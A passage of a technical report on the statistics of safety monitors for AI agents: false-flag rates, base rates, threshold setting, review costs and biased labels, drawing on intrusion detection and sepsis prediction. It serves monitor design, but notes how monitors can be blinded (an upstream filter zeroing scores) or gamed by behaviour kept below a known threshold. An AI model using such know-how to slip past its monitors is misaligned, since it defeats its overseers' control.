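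When the flag rate F is lower than the base rate p, the bound on precision is above 100 percent and so has no effect. But the system then misses at least 1 − F/p of the harmful actions. If it flags 0.05 percent of actions when 0.1 percent are harmful, it misses at least half of the harmful actions.

When harm is rare, the flag rate also gives a close estimate of the false positive rate. Of the 5,000 flags, between 4,900 and 5,000 must be false alarms, so the false positive rate is between 4.9 and 5.0 percent.

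The flag rate does not determine how many harmful actions a system misses. A system that flags 5 percent of actions could catch all 100 harmful ones, but it would catch only about 5 of them if it flagged at random. A low flag rate also does not show that a safeguard works well, since the thresholds may be too high to catch anything.

The bound also requires an upper limit on the base rate. Incident reports can't supply one, because they leave out harm that nobody noticed. If the true base rate might be as high as 1 percent, a team with a 5 percent flag rate can conclude only that precision is no higher than 20 percent.

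### False flags over a session

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, so a user's experience depends on how false flags accumulate. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among n harmless actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Harmless actions checked | Chance of at least one false flag at f = 0.4% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 500 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

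To keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5 percent over 200 actions, the system would need a false positive rate of about 0.026 percent, or 1 in 3,900.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If a check wrongly flags a command because of how the project names its servers, it will probably wrongly flag similar commands too. This dependence doesn't change the average of 0.8 false flags per session of 200 actions, but it does change how the flags are distributed across sessions.

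Suppose each session has 200 actions, and the system wrongly flags 4 percent of the actions in sessions that involve deployments, which are one session in ten, and none in other sessions. The overall false positive rate is still 0.4 percent. About 10 percent of sessions have a false flag, compared with 55 percent under independence, but those sessions have eight on average. Depending on how the false flags are distributed across sessions, the chance of at least one in a session could be anywhere from 0.4 percent, if either all of a session's actions get flagged or none do, to 80 percent, if no session gets more than one.

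Clustered false flags are a bigger problem for systems that stop an agent after repeated flags. If errors were independent, about 5 percent of these sessions would have three or more false flags, compared with about 10 percent in the deployment example.

Misses can cluster as well. If an attack takes three harmful steps and the system misses each independently 17 percent of the time, all three get through in only 0.5 percent of attacks. If the misses share a cause, such as one misleading description that fools the checks at every step, all three get through in 17 percent of attacks.

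### The argument from intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy means judging a positive test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

He imagines a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent are real, so a large drop in detection has little effect on the share of real alarms. He then groups the records into 100,000 events a day and considers a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The office gets about 100 false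 alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

Axelsson concludes that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. He compared published test results with his target of 1 false alarm in 100,000 events. The anomaly detectors all had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than the target, while some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to it.

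He also thinks most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false, and would then ignore the real ones too. His evidence for this was limited to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and included no experiments from computer security. He acknowledges that his numbers depend on the unit of analysis. An intruder who leaves traces in hundreds of records gives the detector many chances to catch him, as does an attack spread over many agent actions.

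Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and found that most detectors of this kind still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. He works out the staffing this would require:

1. A large network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour.
2. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37 percent of them produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour.
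3. An analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, so each shift needs nearly 37,000 analysts.

The error rate in this calculation is almost the same as the 0.4 percent used above. That rate looks good for an agent safeguard mainly because agents take far fewer actions than networks receive packets. The staffing figure is an extreme case because it treats every flagged packet as a separate alert, whereas real products group related packets. Erbacher says only the order of magnitude matters.

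His review of terminology is useful for comparing published safeguards. He found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are false, and even the miss rate. In the example with 1 harmful action in 1,000, these are 0.4, 83 and 17 percent, respectively. He also rejects accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because it depends mostly on how the system handles harmless cases. The system in that example is 99.6 percent accurate, but one that never flags anything would be 99.9 percent accurate.

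*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) gives a practical example of the base rate's effect. Stamp built a detector for malicious uses of ordinary Windows programs, a problem close to judging an agent's shell commands. The detector scores each part of a command and takes the highest score. Precision and recall both averaged above 0.99 in testing, and the detector caught all 83 malicious commands in a further trial, although some of those came from its training data. When Stamp ran it on live commands from many computers, it produced far more false positives than he expected. He doesn't say how many, but he recommends against letting such a detector raise alerts without further filtering.

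### A measured case: the Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have better data on this problem than agent developers do, because they eventually find out which patients were ill. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a composite risk score does, but its weights were fitted to past cases.

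Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The software scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The full table of results can be calculated from their published counts.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
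| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospitalizations, and the model raised alerts in 18 percent. It missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. The alerts identified just 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

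The base rate explains only part of this low precision. With 2,552 cases of sepsis and 6,971 hospitalizations with alerts, the flag rate limited precision to at most 37 percent, even if every case had triggered an alert. Actual precision was only a third of that because the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, whereas a flag from the agent safeguard in the earlier example multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 208.

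Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though its analysis wasn't wrong. Agent developers face the same choice of definition when they decide what counts as a harmful action.

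The problem persisted with a better model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This version ranked patients far better than the first. But at thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged visits involved sepsis, partly because the condition was rarer in this study.

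The new data also include a real example of dependent errors. At Michigan, about 4 percent of predictions for patients who never developed sepsis were false alarms, and a typical patient had 93 predictions. If the errors had been independent, a patient with 93 predictions would have had about a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Even a patient with 19 predictions, a number three quarters of patients reached, would have had a 54 percent chance. Only 17 percent of patients had a false alarm, because the same patients triggered them repeatedly.

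One response to repeated alarms is to mute them for a while. In the four health systems, an eight-hour mute would have greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a different hospital network, reports that muting lowered the chance that a case of sepsis ranks above a case without it from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was probably because an early false alarm silenced the alerts just before sepsis began. An agent safeguard that stopped flagging similar actions once a reviewer had approved one could fail in the same way.

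### The cost of review, and when it is worth paying

The table below gives the review time for 100,000 actions, or 500 sessions of 200 actions each. Five minutes per flag matches the 12 alerts an hour in Erbacher's calculation, and one minute is an optimistic figure for simple cases. The last column assumes 1 action in 1,000 is harmful.

| Flag rate | Flags | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 1 minute each | Highest possible precision |
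|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 42 | 8 | 20% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 10% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 417 | 83 | 2% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1,667 | 333 | 0.5% |

If the company runs 100,000 actions a day and each flag takes five minutes to review, a flag rate of 0.5 percent requires about five reviewers working eight-hour days, and a rate of 5 percent requires 52.

Low precision can still be a good bargain. Suppose reviewing a flag costs c and stopping a harmful action saves H on average. Reviewing flags then pays for itself whenever

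precision > c / H

If a five-minute review costs $5 and a harmful action costs $2,000, reviewing flagged actions saves money when precision exceeds 0.25 percent. At 2 percent, the company spends $250 on reviews for each $2,000 loss it prevents.

The calculation leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for an answer. If each delay costs another $20, the break-even precision rises to 1.25 percent. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise half, the required precision doubles. They may well recognise fewer as precision falls, since at 2 percent precision a reviewer who approves every flagged action without reading it will be right 98 percent of the time. Axelsson had the same worry about operators, and it makes the last rows of the table look worse than their hours alone suggest.

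An automatic review needs no human labour, but false alarms can still do damage. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measures this for reasoning steps, not agent actions. An outside monitor flags a step that looks wrong, and the model reconsiders it. In some cases the monitor could be wrong more than 70 percent of the time and the model would still get more answers right overall. But with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, false alarms disrupted 13 to 23 percent of sound reasoning, depending on the method, and the monitor had to be right 56 to 59 percent of the time to break even.

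## Setting the thresholds for allowing, reviewing and blocking

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how likely that particular action is to be harmful, so a threshold can be too low even when precision across all flags is above break-even. Suppose a review costs $5 and a harmful action costs $5,000, so reviews pay for themselves when precision is above 0.1 percent. A system flags 10,000 actions. The 1,000 with the highest scores include 100 harmful ones, and the other 9,000 include 4. Overall precision is about 1 percent, ten times the break-even level. But reviewing the lower 9,000 costs $45,000 and prevents only $20,000 of harm, so the threshold should be higher.

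### Thresholds from costs

If the score is a calibrated probability of harm, the right threshold follows from the costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for a choice between two decisions. Applied to flagging, it says to flag an action when its probability of harm is at least

p* = (C_fh − C_ah) / (C_fh − C_ah + C_am − C_fm)

C_fh is the cost of flagging a harmless action, and C_ah is the cost of allowing one. C_am is the cost of allowing a harmful action, and C_fm is the cost of flagging one. Here a review costs $5 whatever it finds, allowing a harmless action costs nothing, and allowing a harmful one costs $5,000. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 4,995) = 0.001.

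The probability threshold for reviewing an action should depend on how much harm the action could do. If the worst outcome would cost $50, a $5 review makes sense only when the chance of harm is above 10 percent. If it would cost $50,000, the same review makes sense above 1 in 10,000. A system with calibrated probabilities should therefore compare the expected loss, which is probability times cost, with the price of a review.

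A second threshold separates review from blocking. Suppose blocking a harmless action costs $100 in lost work. If reviewers make no mistakes, blocking is cheaper than review only when (1 − p) × 100 is less than the $5 cost of a review, which means the probability of harm, p, is above 95 percent. If reviewers wrongly approve 10 percent of harmful actions, the expected cost of a review rises to 5 + 500p, and blocking is cheaper above about 16 percent. The threshold for review rises only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, so the quality of the reviewers mainly affects the blocking threshold. With no reviewers, the system should block anything above 100/5,100, or about 2 percent.

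None of this works with an uncalibrated score. The invented company's routine export scores 0.285 and its public web page 0.23. A threshold of 0.001 on that scale would send nearly every action to review, because a single check with a result above zero would usually push the score past it. The company could keep its score and use labelled actions to estimate the probability of harm at each level, but the estimates would have to be accurate for probabilities near 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 labelled actions in one band of scores include 10 harmful ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. That range includes the 0.1 percent threshold, so the company still couldn't tell whether to review actions in that band.

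Calibration on test data can also mislead, because it depends on how common harm was in those data. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that scores an agent's whole plan before it runs, rather than a single action. They fitted a risk score to synthetic plans and then calibrated it, which reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.085 to 0.013. But 103 of the 128 test plans were unsafe, so a plan with a calibrated risk of 0.75 was slightly safer than average. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the score distinguished plans equally well, the same plan would have a risk of about 0.07 percent, which is too low to justify a $5 review in the example above.

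### Thresholds from review capacity

A team that can't estimate the cost of harm can usually set the review threshold by how many actions its reviewers can check. Five people who spend five minutes on each review can check 480 of the company's 100,000 daily actions in an eight-hour day, so the team sets the threshold to flag the top 0.48 percent of scores. This method doesn't need labels or calibration, but the score must rank actions sensibly.

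The system has to act before it has seen all of the day's scores, so in practice it sets the threshold from recent scores, and the number of flags varies from day to day. Even if flags arrived independently, a threshold that produced an average of 480 a day would exceed the reviewers' capacity on almost half of all days. To exceed it on only about one day in 20, the team should aim for an average of about 445. The average should be lower still if flags arrive in clusters, as they probably would during a deployment.

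A points system may not allow such fine adjustment because many actions get the same score. If 3 percent of actions score exactly 40, a threshold of 40 flags all of them and a threshold of 41 flags none.

A threshold set at a percentile flags the same share of actions however many are harmful, which is its main weakness. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a security system for university records that scores people's sessions, not the actions of AI agents. One of its alerts fires when a user generates payment numbers faster than the 99th percentile for that class of user. If behaviour stays the same, about 1 percent of measurements will exceed that limit even when nobody is committing fraud.

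If the company with 100,000 actions a day flags the top 1 percent, it gets 1,000 false alarms on a day with no harmful actions. On a day with 5,000 harmful actions, a strict quota of 1,000 flags misses at least 4,000 of them. A threshold fixed in advance from last month's scores could flag all 5,000, but the reviewers would have more than ten times as many cases as they can handle.

Review capacity also doesn't show whether the team is the right size. If actions just above the threshold have a 1 percent chance of causing $5,000 of harm, each $5 review prevents $50 of harm on average, and the company should hire more reviewers. At a 0.01 percent chance, a review prevents only 50 cents of harm on average, less than it costs, so some of the reviewers' time is wasted.

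### Thresholds from harmless traffic

Statisticians have a more careful version of the percentile rule, which uses conformal p-values. It works as follows:

1. Collect n harmless actions that played no part in designing the score, and score them.
2. When a new action arrives, count how many of the n actions scored at least as high. Call this number k.
3. Calculate the p-value, (k + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the new action if its p-value is no greater than α, the false positive rate that the team will accept.

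Suppose the company has 999 harmless actions and α is 1 percent. An unusual export scores 0.43, and six of the 999 scored as high or higher. Its p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.007, so the system flags it. This means that a harmless action would rarely score so high, not that there is a 99.3 percent chance that the export is harmful.

This method guarantees that the system flags a harmless action with probability at most α. If a new harmless action comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 1 percent chance. Ties can only lower that chance. The argument holds whether or not the score is calibrated.

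Very low false positive rates require many examples of harmless actions. With n examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1 percent requires at least 99 and a target of 0.1 percent requires 999. Keeping the chance of a false flag in a 200-action session to about 5 percent would take a rate of 1 in 3,900, which requires 3,899 examples.

Even with just enough examples, the actual false positive rate can miss the target, because the guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have collected. With 999 examples and a target of 1 percent, the rate from any one sample will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. With 99,999 examples, it will usually be between 0.94 and 1.06 percent. These ranges assume independent actions, and 999 actions from five long sessions contain much less information than 999 from different sessions.

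The guarantee also fails when future traffic differs from past traffic. Walusimbi and Ssentongo warn that legitimate use surges during course registration and examinations, which would cause a surge of false alarms unless the baselines account for the season. An agent's work can shift similarly. If a tenth of its actions come from a new kind of project in which 6 percent of harmless actions exceed the old threshold, the overall false positive rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent.

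Since false positive rates differ between tasks, a team can also calculate a separate threshold for each kind of task if it has enough harmless examples of each. These can come from ordinary logs, and a few harmful actions in the sample have little effect as long as α is well above the base rate of harmful actions. Suppose 10,000 logged actions include 10 undetected harmful ones, which have the ten highest scores. At an α of 1 percent, the threshold is the 100th highest score. Ten of the top 100 actions are harmful, so the false positive rate falls to about 0.9 percent. But at an α of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the tenth highest score, so a new attack would have to score as high as one of the harmful actions the team had missed.

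If a team cleans the sample by leaving out everything the system has flagged, it also removes the highest-scoring harmless actions, so the top 1 percent of what remains starts at a lower score. If the team repeats this every month, the system will be flagging about 12 percent of harmless actions after a year.

The procedure uses no data on harmful actions, so it gives no information about misses. Even random scores would meet the guarantee.

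### Calibrating on harmful actions instead

The same reasoning can limit misses if a team has harmful examples. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sorts the scores of n harmful examples from lowest to highest and uses the score in position (n + 1) × β, rounded down, as the threshold, where β is the acceptable miss rate. The system blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. With 99 harmful examples and a β of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth lowest score. The average miss rate is then at most 5 percent, provided that future harmful actions resemble the examples. This method does not limit false positives.

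With too few harmful examples, the position rounds down to zero and the system has to block everything. When β is 5 percent, this happens with fewer than 19 examples. Ray tried the method on 132 descriptions of tasks, rather than actions, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 35 described an attacker's goal. Each threshold came from half the data, which included 17 or 18 harmful examples, so at 5 percent all 23 models that Ray tested as judges blocked everything. At 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate tasks.

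A smaller test used 60 labelled tool calls. With an acceptable miss rate of 10 percent, the share of harmless calls blocked was 100 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 58 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The same acceptable miss rate can therefore lead to blocking almost no harmless calls or all of them, depending on how well the score separates harmful calls from harmless ones. Sixty calls are too few to show that the 3 percent rate would hold elsewhere.

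The simplest version of Ray's method needs more harmful examples for longer tasks. To keep the chance of a miss to 5 percent over a task with 20 harmful steps, it allows a 0.25 percent chance at each step, which requires at least 399 harmful examples. Ray also describes a version that avoids dividing the 5 percent among steps, but it must be calibrated on examples of complete tasks.

### Conventional thresholds and local tuning

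Many systems start from a default threshold. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, adds points to a request's score for every rule the request matches. A critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The default threshold for incoming requests is 5, so a request can be blocked for one critical match or for a warning and a notice together.

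Administrators of a new site often start with the threshold well above the default, so that the firewall records matches but blocks almost nothing. They look at which rules match legitimate requests, switch off or narrow those rules for the affected parts of the site, and lower the threshold in steps to the default. Most of the tuning therefore changes the rules. An agent's owner could do the same. The method depends on someone recognising legitimate requests in the log, and the firewall gives little protection during the early stages.

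The default of 5 at least has a clear meaning in terms of the points. Walusimbi and Ssentongo divide their weighted score at 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85 and give no reason for these values. Of the 22,189 simulated sessions in their test, 20,323 scored below 0.35 and 1,853 scored at least 0.85. The other 13 fell in between, and moving the thresholds within that range could have changed the treatment of only those sessions. In real use, more sessions may score in that range, and then the exact values would matter.

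Fernandez calls his protocol's default thresholds "engineering choices". To test whether his results depend on them, he applies five pairs of thresholds to the same 20 requests in Experiment 11.

| Setting | Allow up to | Deny from | Allowed | Sent to review | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 29 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Moderately strict | 34 | 65 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Default | 39 | 70 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
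| Moderately relaxed | 44 | 75 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Relaxed | 49 | 80 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

He reports a false denial rate of zero for every setting, where a false denial means denying a request that the default setting allows. This is not a false positive rate, because nobody judged by an outside standard whether the requests were harmless.

The result of zero false denials was also inevitable for any set of requests under this definition, because a request that the default allows scores at most 39 and the strictest setting denies only scores of 60 or more. Only six of the 20 requests were eligible to count as false denials. The strictest setting denies three more requests than the default, but the default sends those three to review, so the measure ignores them. If a supervisor would have approved them, they are the false denials an operator would most want to know about.

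The results don't single out the default, because the zero is the same for all five settings and the moderately relaxed setting gives exactly the same decisions as the default. Fernandez nevertheless concludes that the default is a local optimum and that the results justify it. The experiment does show that small changes to the thresholds affect only a few requests in this set. For example, one of the 20 requests scores between 35 and 39, and three score between 60 and 69.

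Fernandez suggests four sets of starting values, for deployments ranging from internal tools to critical infrastructure, and tells operators to adjust them according to observed denial rates. All four keep the thresholds at 39 and 70. They differ in how many denials lock an agent out, how long the lock lasts and how many repeated requests count as unusual. However, relaxing the settings until complaints stop doesn't show an operator whether the system is allowing actions it should have stopped.

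A falling flag rate can still be a useful warning. In another of Fernandez's experiments, a filter upstream of the protocol strips out the details that raise a request's score. Every request then scores zero, and the flag rate falls from 70 percent to zero while the protocol appears to work normally. He therefore adds a monitor that raises an alert if fewer than 10 percent of the last 40 requests were flagged, or if the rate drops sharply. The sharp drop seems the better signal, because a safeguard that normally flags 1 percent of actions would set off the 10 percent alert permanently. For his starting values, Fernandez assumes that a typical business agent will normally have 60 to 80 percent of its requests flagged, and few teams could review that many.

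### When hard rules decide first

Thresholds have little effect if other parts of the system have already made the decision. The monitor in *NEXUS* combines nine hard rules and an inspection of each tool's inputs with its calibrated risk score. The rules and the inspection report violations with a severity, and the monitor works down this list until something applies:

1. If there are two or more critical violations, it blocks the plan.
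2. If there is one critical violation, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm.
3. If there is a high-severity violation, it asks the user to confirm.
4. If there is a medium-severity violation, it sends the plan back to the agent for revision.
5. If the score is at least 0.70, it asks the user to confirm.
6. Otherwise, it allows the plan.

The 0.75 threshold can affect only whether a plan is blocked or sent for confirmation. Only the 0.70 threshold can affect whether an unsafe plan runs, and it applies only to plans with no violation of medium severity or above.

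Hossain and colleagues tried different pairs of thresholds on their synthetic plans. The monitor stopped 94.2 percent of unsafe plans with every pair, and the share of safe plans it stopped didn't change either. They explain that the rules and the inspection respond to every unsafe plan, but that can't be quite right, because the monitor allowed six of the 103 unsafe plans. Those six must have had no serious violation and a score below every threshold tried, including one as low as 0.10. Changing the thresholds within that range could not have stopped them, but a new rule might have.

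The score made the monitor block 35 plans that it would otherwise have sent for confirmation. Blocking was the labelled answer for all 35, so the share of plans that got exactly the right response rose from 37 to 64 percent. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the score stopped only 38 percent of unsafe plans, so a team that removed the rules and kept the thresholds would have a far weaker safeguard.

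Hossain and colleagues conclude that operators can change the thresholds without reducing safety, but their result supports this only for plans that the rules already cover. In a separate test of 200 plans written without reference to the rules' vocabulary, the monitor allowed 23 of the 165 that needed some intervention and stopped 16 of the 35 that should have run. They do not report how different thresholds performed on that test, where the choice may well have mattered more.

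The way the thresholds were chosen also raises doubts. The training and test sets add up to 428 plans, the size of the whole benchmark, so the 63 plans used to choose thresholds may have come from one of those sets.

They also tried choosing the thresholds that gave the lowest total penalty. Their formula adds a penalty for each unsafe plan allowed and each safe plan stopped, plus 0.1 for a revision, 0.3 for a confirmation and 1 for a block. They report that 0.75 and 0.70 were best for all 25 combinations of values for the first two penalties, because these thresholds gave the most exactly right responses. But the formula doesn't lower the penalty when a response is right. The totals from the first two penalties never varied with the thresholds, so the lowest overall total should come from whichever thresholds block least, even for plans that ought to be blocked.

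### Thresholds that change during a task

A known, fixed threshold encourages behaviour that scores below it. It also treats the first and tenth warnings in a task the same way, although earlier events in the task may change what a score means.

Du and colleagues put separate limits on an agent's running totals, and these limits change during a task. They group past requests into categories of similar tasks and set each limit's starting value at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs in that category. If future runs resemble past ones, each limit will stop about 5 percent of harmless runs at least once. With three limits, between 5 and 15 percent of harmless runs will be interrupted, depending on how often the same runs exceed more than one limit.

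After each interruption, the system multiplies the limit by 1.5 but doesn't loosen the explicit constraints. An agent with a limit of 20 tool calls has to reconsider when it passes 20, and then again at 30, 45 and about 67. If it makes 500 calls, it gets eight interruptions instead of 480. This reduces interruptions to long, legitimate tasks, but the limit rises in the same way for an agent that an attacker has misled.

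A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest limits from any category. This avoids false alarms on tasks for which the system has no baseline, but gives those tasks the least protection. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, the complete system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent without reducing the share of tasks completed. The complete system also uses explicit constraints, so this result doesn't show how much the adaptive limits contributed.

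Ray uses a small model to calculate the loss a fixed threshold can cause. An agent proposes an action, and if the system blocks it, the agent proposes one more. The first proposal has a high score 40 percent of the time and a low score otherwise. It is a violation 80 percent of the time when the score is high and 20 percent when it is low. The second proposal always has the same low score, but it is a violation 60 percent of the time if the first scored high and only 2 percent if the first scored low.

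The table shows the average number of harmless proposals that the system has to block per task to keep unsafe outcomes to 5 percent.

| What the system can use | Harmless proposals blocked per task |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 1.137 |
| The current score and whether this is the first or second proposal | 0.863 |
| The full history | 0.551 |

With a fixed threshold, the system has to treat every low score alike, so it blocks many second proposals that are almost certainly harmless. If it uses the full history, it can always block the second proposal after a high first score and always allow it after a low one. To reach exactly 5 percent, it also allows low-scoring first proposals in about 35 percent of tasks and blocks them in the rest.

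The advantage is large because Ray built the model so that the history contains information the score lacks. He presents the result as an exact calculation for an invented case and doesn't claim that real agents behave this way. Without any safeguard, 44 percent of the tasks in the model would end in a violation, far more than in ordinary use.

The broader lesson is about what happens after a block. Let λ be the cost of a violation and w the cost of blocking a harmless action. Ray's rule is to block when

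λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where Γ is how much higher the expected future cost is after blocking than after allowing. If blocking changes nothing later, Γ is zero and the rule gives the same threshold as before, about 2 percent with costs of $5,000 and $100. If a blocked agent tends to try something riskier, and this adds $50 to the expected future cost, the threshold rises to about 2.9 percent. A team can't work out Γ from logs of an agent that was never blocked.

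Ray also ran a real agent with and without a safeguard, 949 times under each condition. A 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12 percent of calls and reduced successful attacks to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as evidence that blocking an action can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. This assumes that they weren't due to chance differences between runs. If he is right, a threshold that does well on replayed logs should also be tested on a running agent with the safeguard on.

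## Estimating error rates when few actions are labelled

A company that runs a safeguard collects some labelled actions every day, because people examine what the system flags. They rarely examine anything else.

### Why ordinary operation gives biased labels

In the running example, the system flagged 278 of 10,000 actions, including 80 harmful ones, and allowed the other 9,722, including 20 harmful ones. If reviewers look only at the flagged actions, the miss rate appears to be zero, because every harmful action they see is one the system caught. The false positive rate appears to be 100 percent, because every harmless action they see was flagged. The true rates are 20 percent and 2 percent. Of these three measures, reviewers can correctly calculate only precision, which is 80 of 278, or about 29 percent.

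Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy after an abnormal scan, so they rarely find out whether patients with normal scans were ill. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for this bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

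| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, or 9 percent. The correction assumes that these patients are typical of all patients with the same scan result. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have the disease (100 × 50/75), and so do 50 of the 400 with normal scans (400 × 5/40). The scan therefore misses 50 of 117 cases, or 43 percent.

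The assumption fails if anything besides the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. It usually fails for agents, because people hear about allowed actions mainly through complaints. Suppose users complain about 4 of the 20 missed actions and about no harmless ones. Without the correction, the estimated miss rate is 4 in 84, or 5 percent. The correction makes the estimate even worse. All four allowed actions that anyone examined were harmful, so it would count all 9,722 allowed actions as harmful.

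Researchers can easily overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26 percent had this bias and their authors hadn't recognised it.

### What counts as a label

Approval clicks are plentiful but unreliable as labels. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. A click on "approve" can mean that the user read the command and agreed with it, or only that they wanted to dismiss the prompt. A denial does not prove harm either, since the user may have wanted the job done differently.

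Even careful reviewers disagree, often about what the user authorized. In one case from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), an AI agent had to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, but it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator judged that this exceeded the authorization, while an AI judge accepted the extra details as context. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs.

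In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had five professional penetration testers label 4,897 tool calls by security agents. Each tester decided independently whether a call went beyond the limits in the user's request. The testers were unanimous on 88.1 percent of the calls and disagreed on about 580, more than the roughly 380 that the majority judged to be violations.

High agreement can mean little when nearly every action is harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

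κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers agreed on the correctness of 95.5 percent of 200 agent calls. But one marked 197 calls correct and the other 192, so they would have agreed on about 94.6 percent by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.17. On safety, they agreed on 98.5 percent of calls and kappa was 0.79. Agreement among the penetration testers was 0.64 on a version of kappa for several raters.

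Even a low rate of reviewer error can produce more false misses than there are real ones. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5 percent of harmless actions as harmful, the 9,702 harmless actions that the system allowed produce about 49 false misses, compared with 20 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every allowed action that the first reviewer labels harmful. This won't recover harmful actions that the first reviewer failed to recognise.

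### What the partial substitutes measure

A team can estimate the false positive rate by running the safeguard on ordinary traffic and assuming that all of it is harmless. Anthropic's 0.4 percent comes from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the company doesn't mention labelling them in its post. If some of the traffic is harmful, any harmful actions that the safeguard flags are counted as false alarms. This makes the estimate too high, provided the safeguard is more likely to flag a harmful action than a harmless one.

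*Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied the same reasoning to mass testing in Slovakia. It treated every positive result as false to get an upper limit on the test's false positive rate in each of 79 counties, then used the lowest limit. A team running agents can't take a limit from the project with the lowest rate of flagged actions and apply it to other projects, because false positive rates differ between kinds of work.

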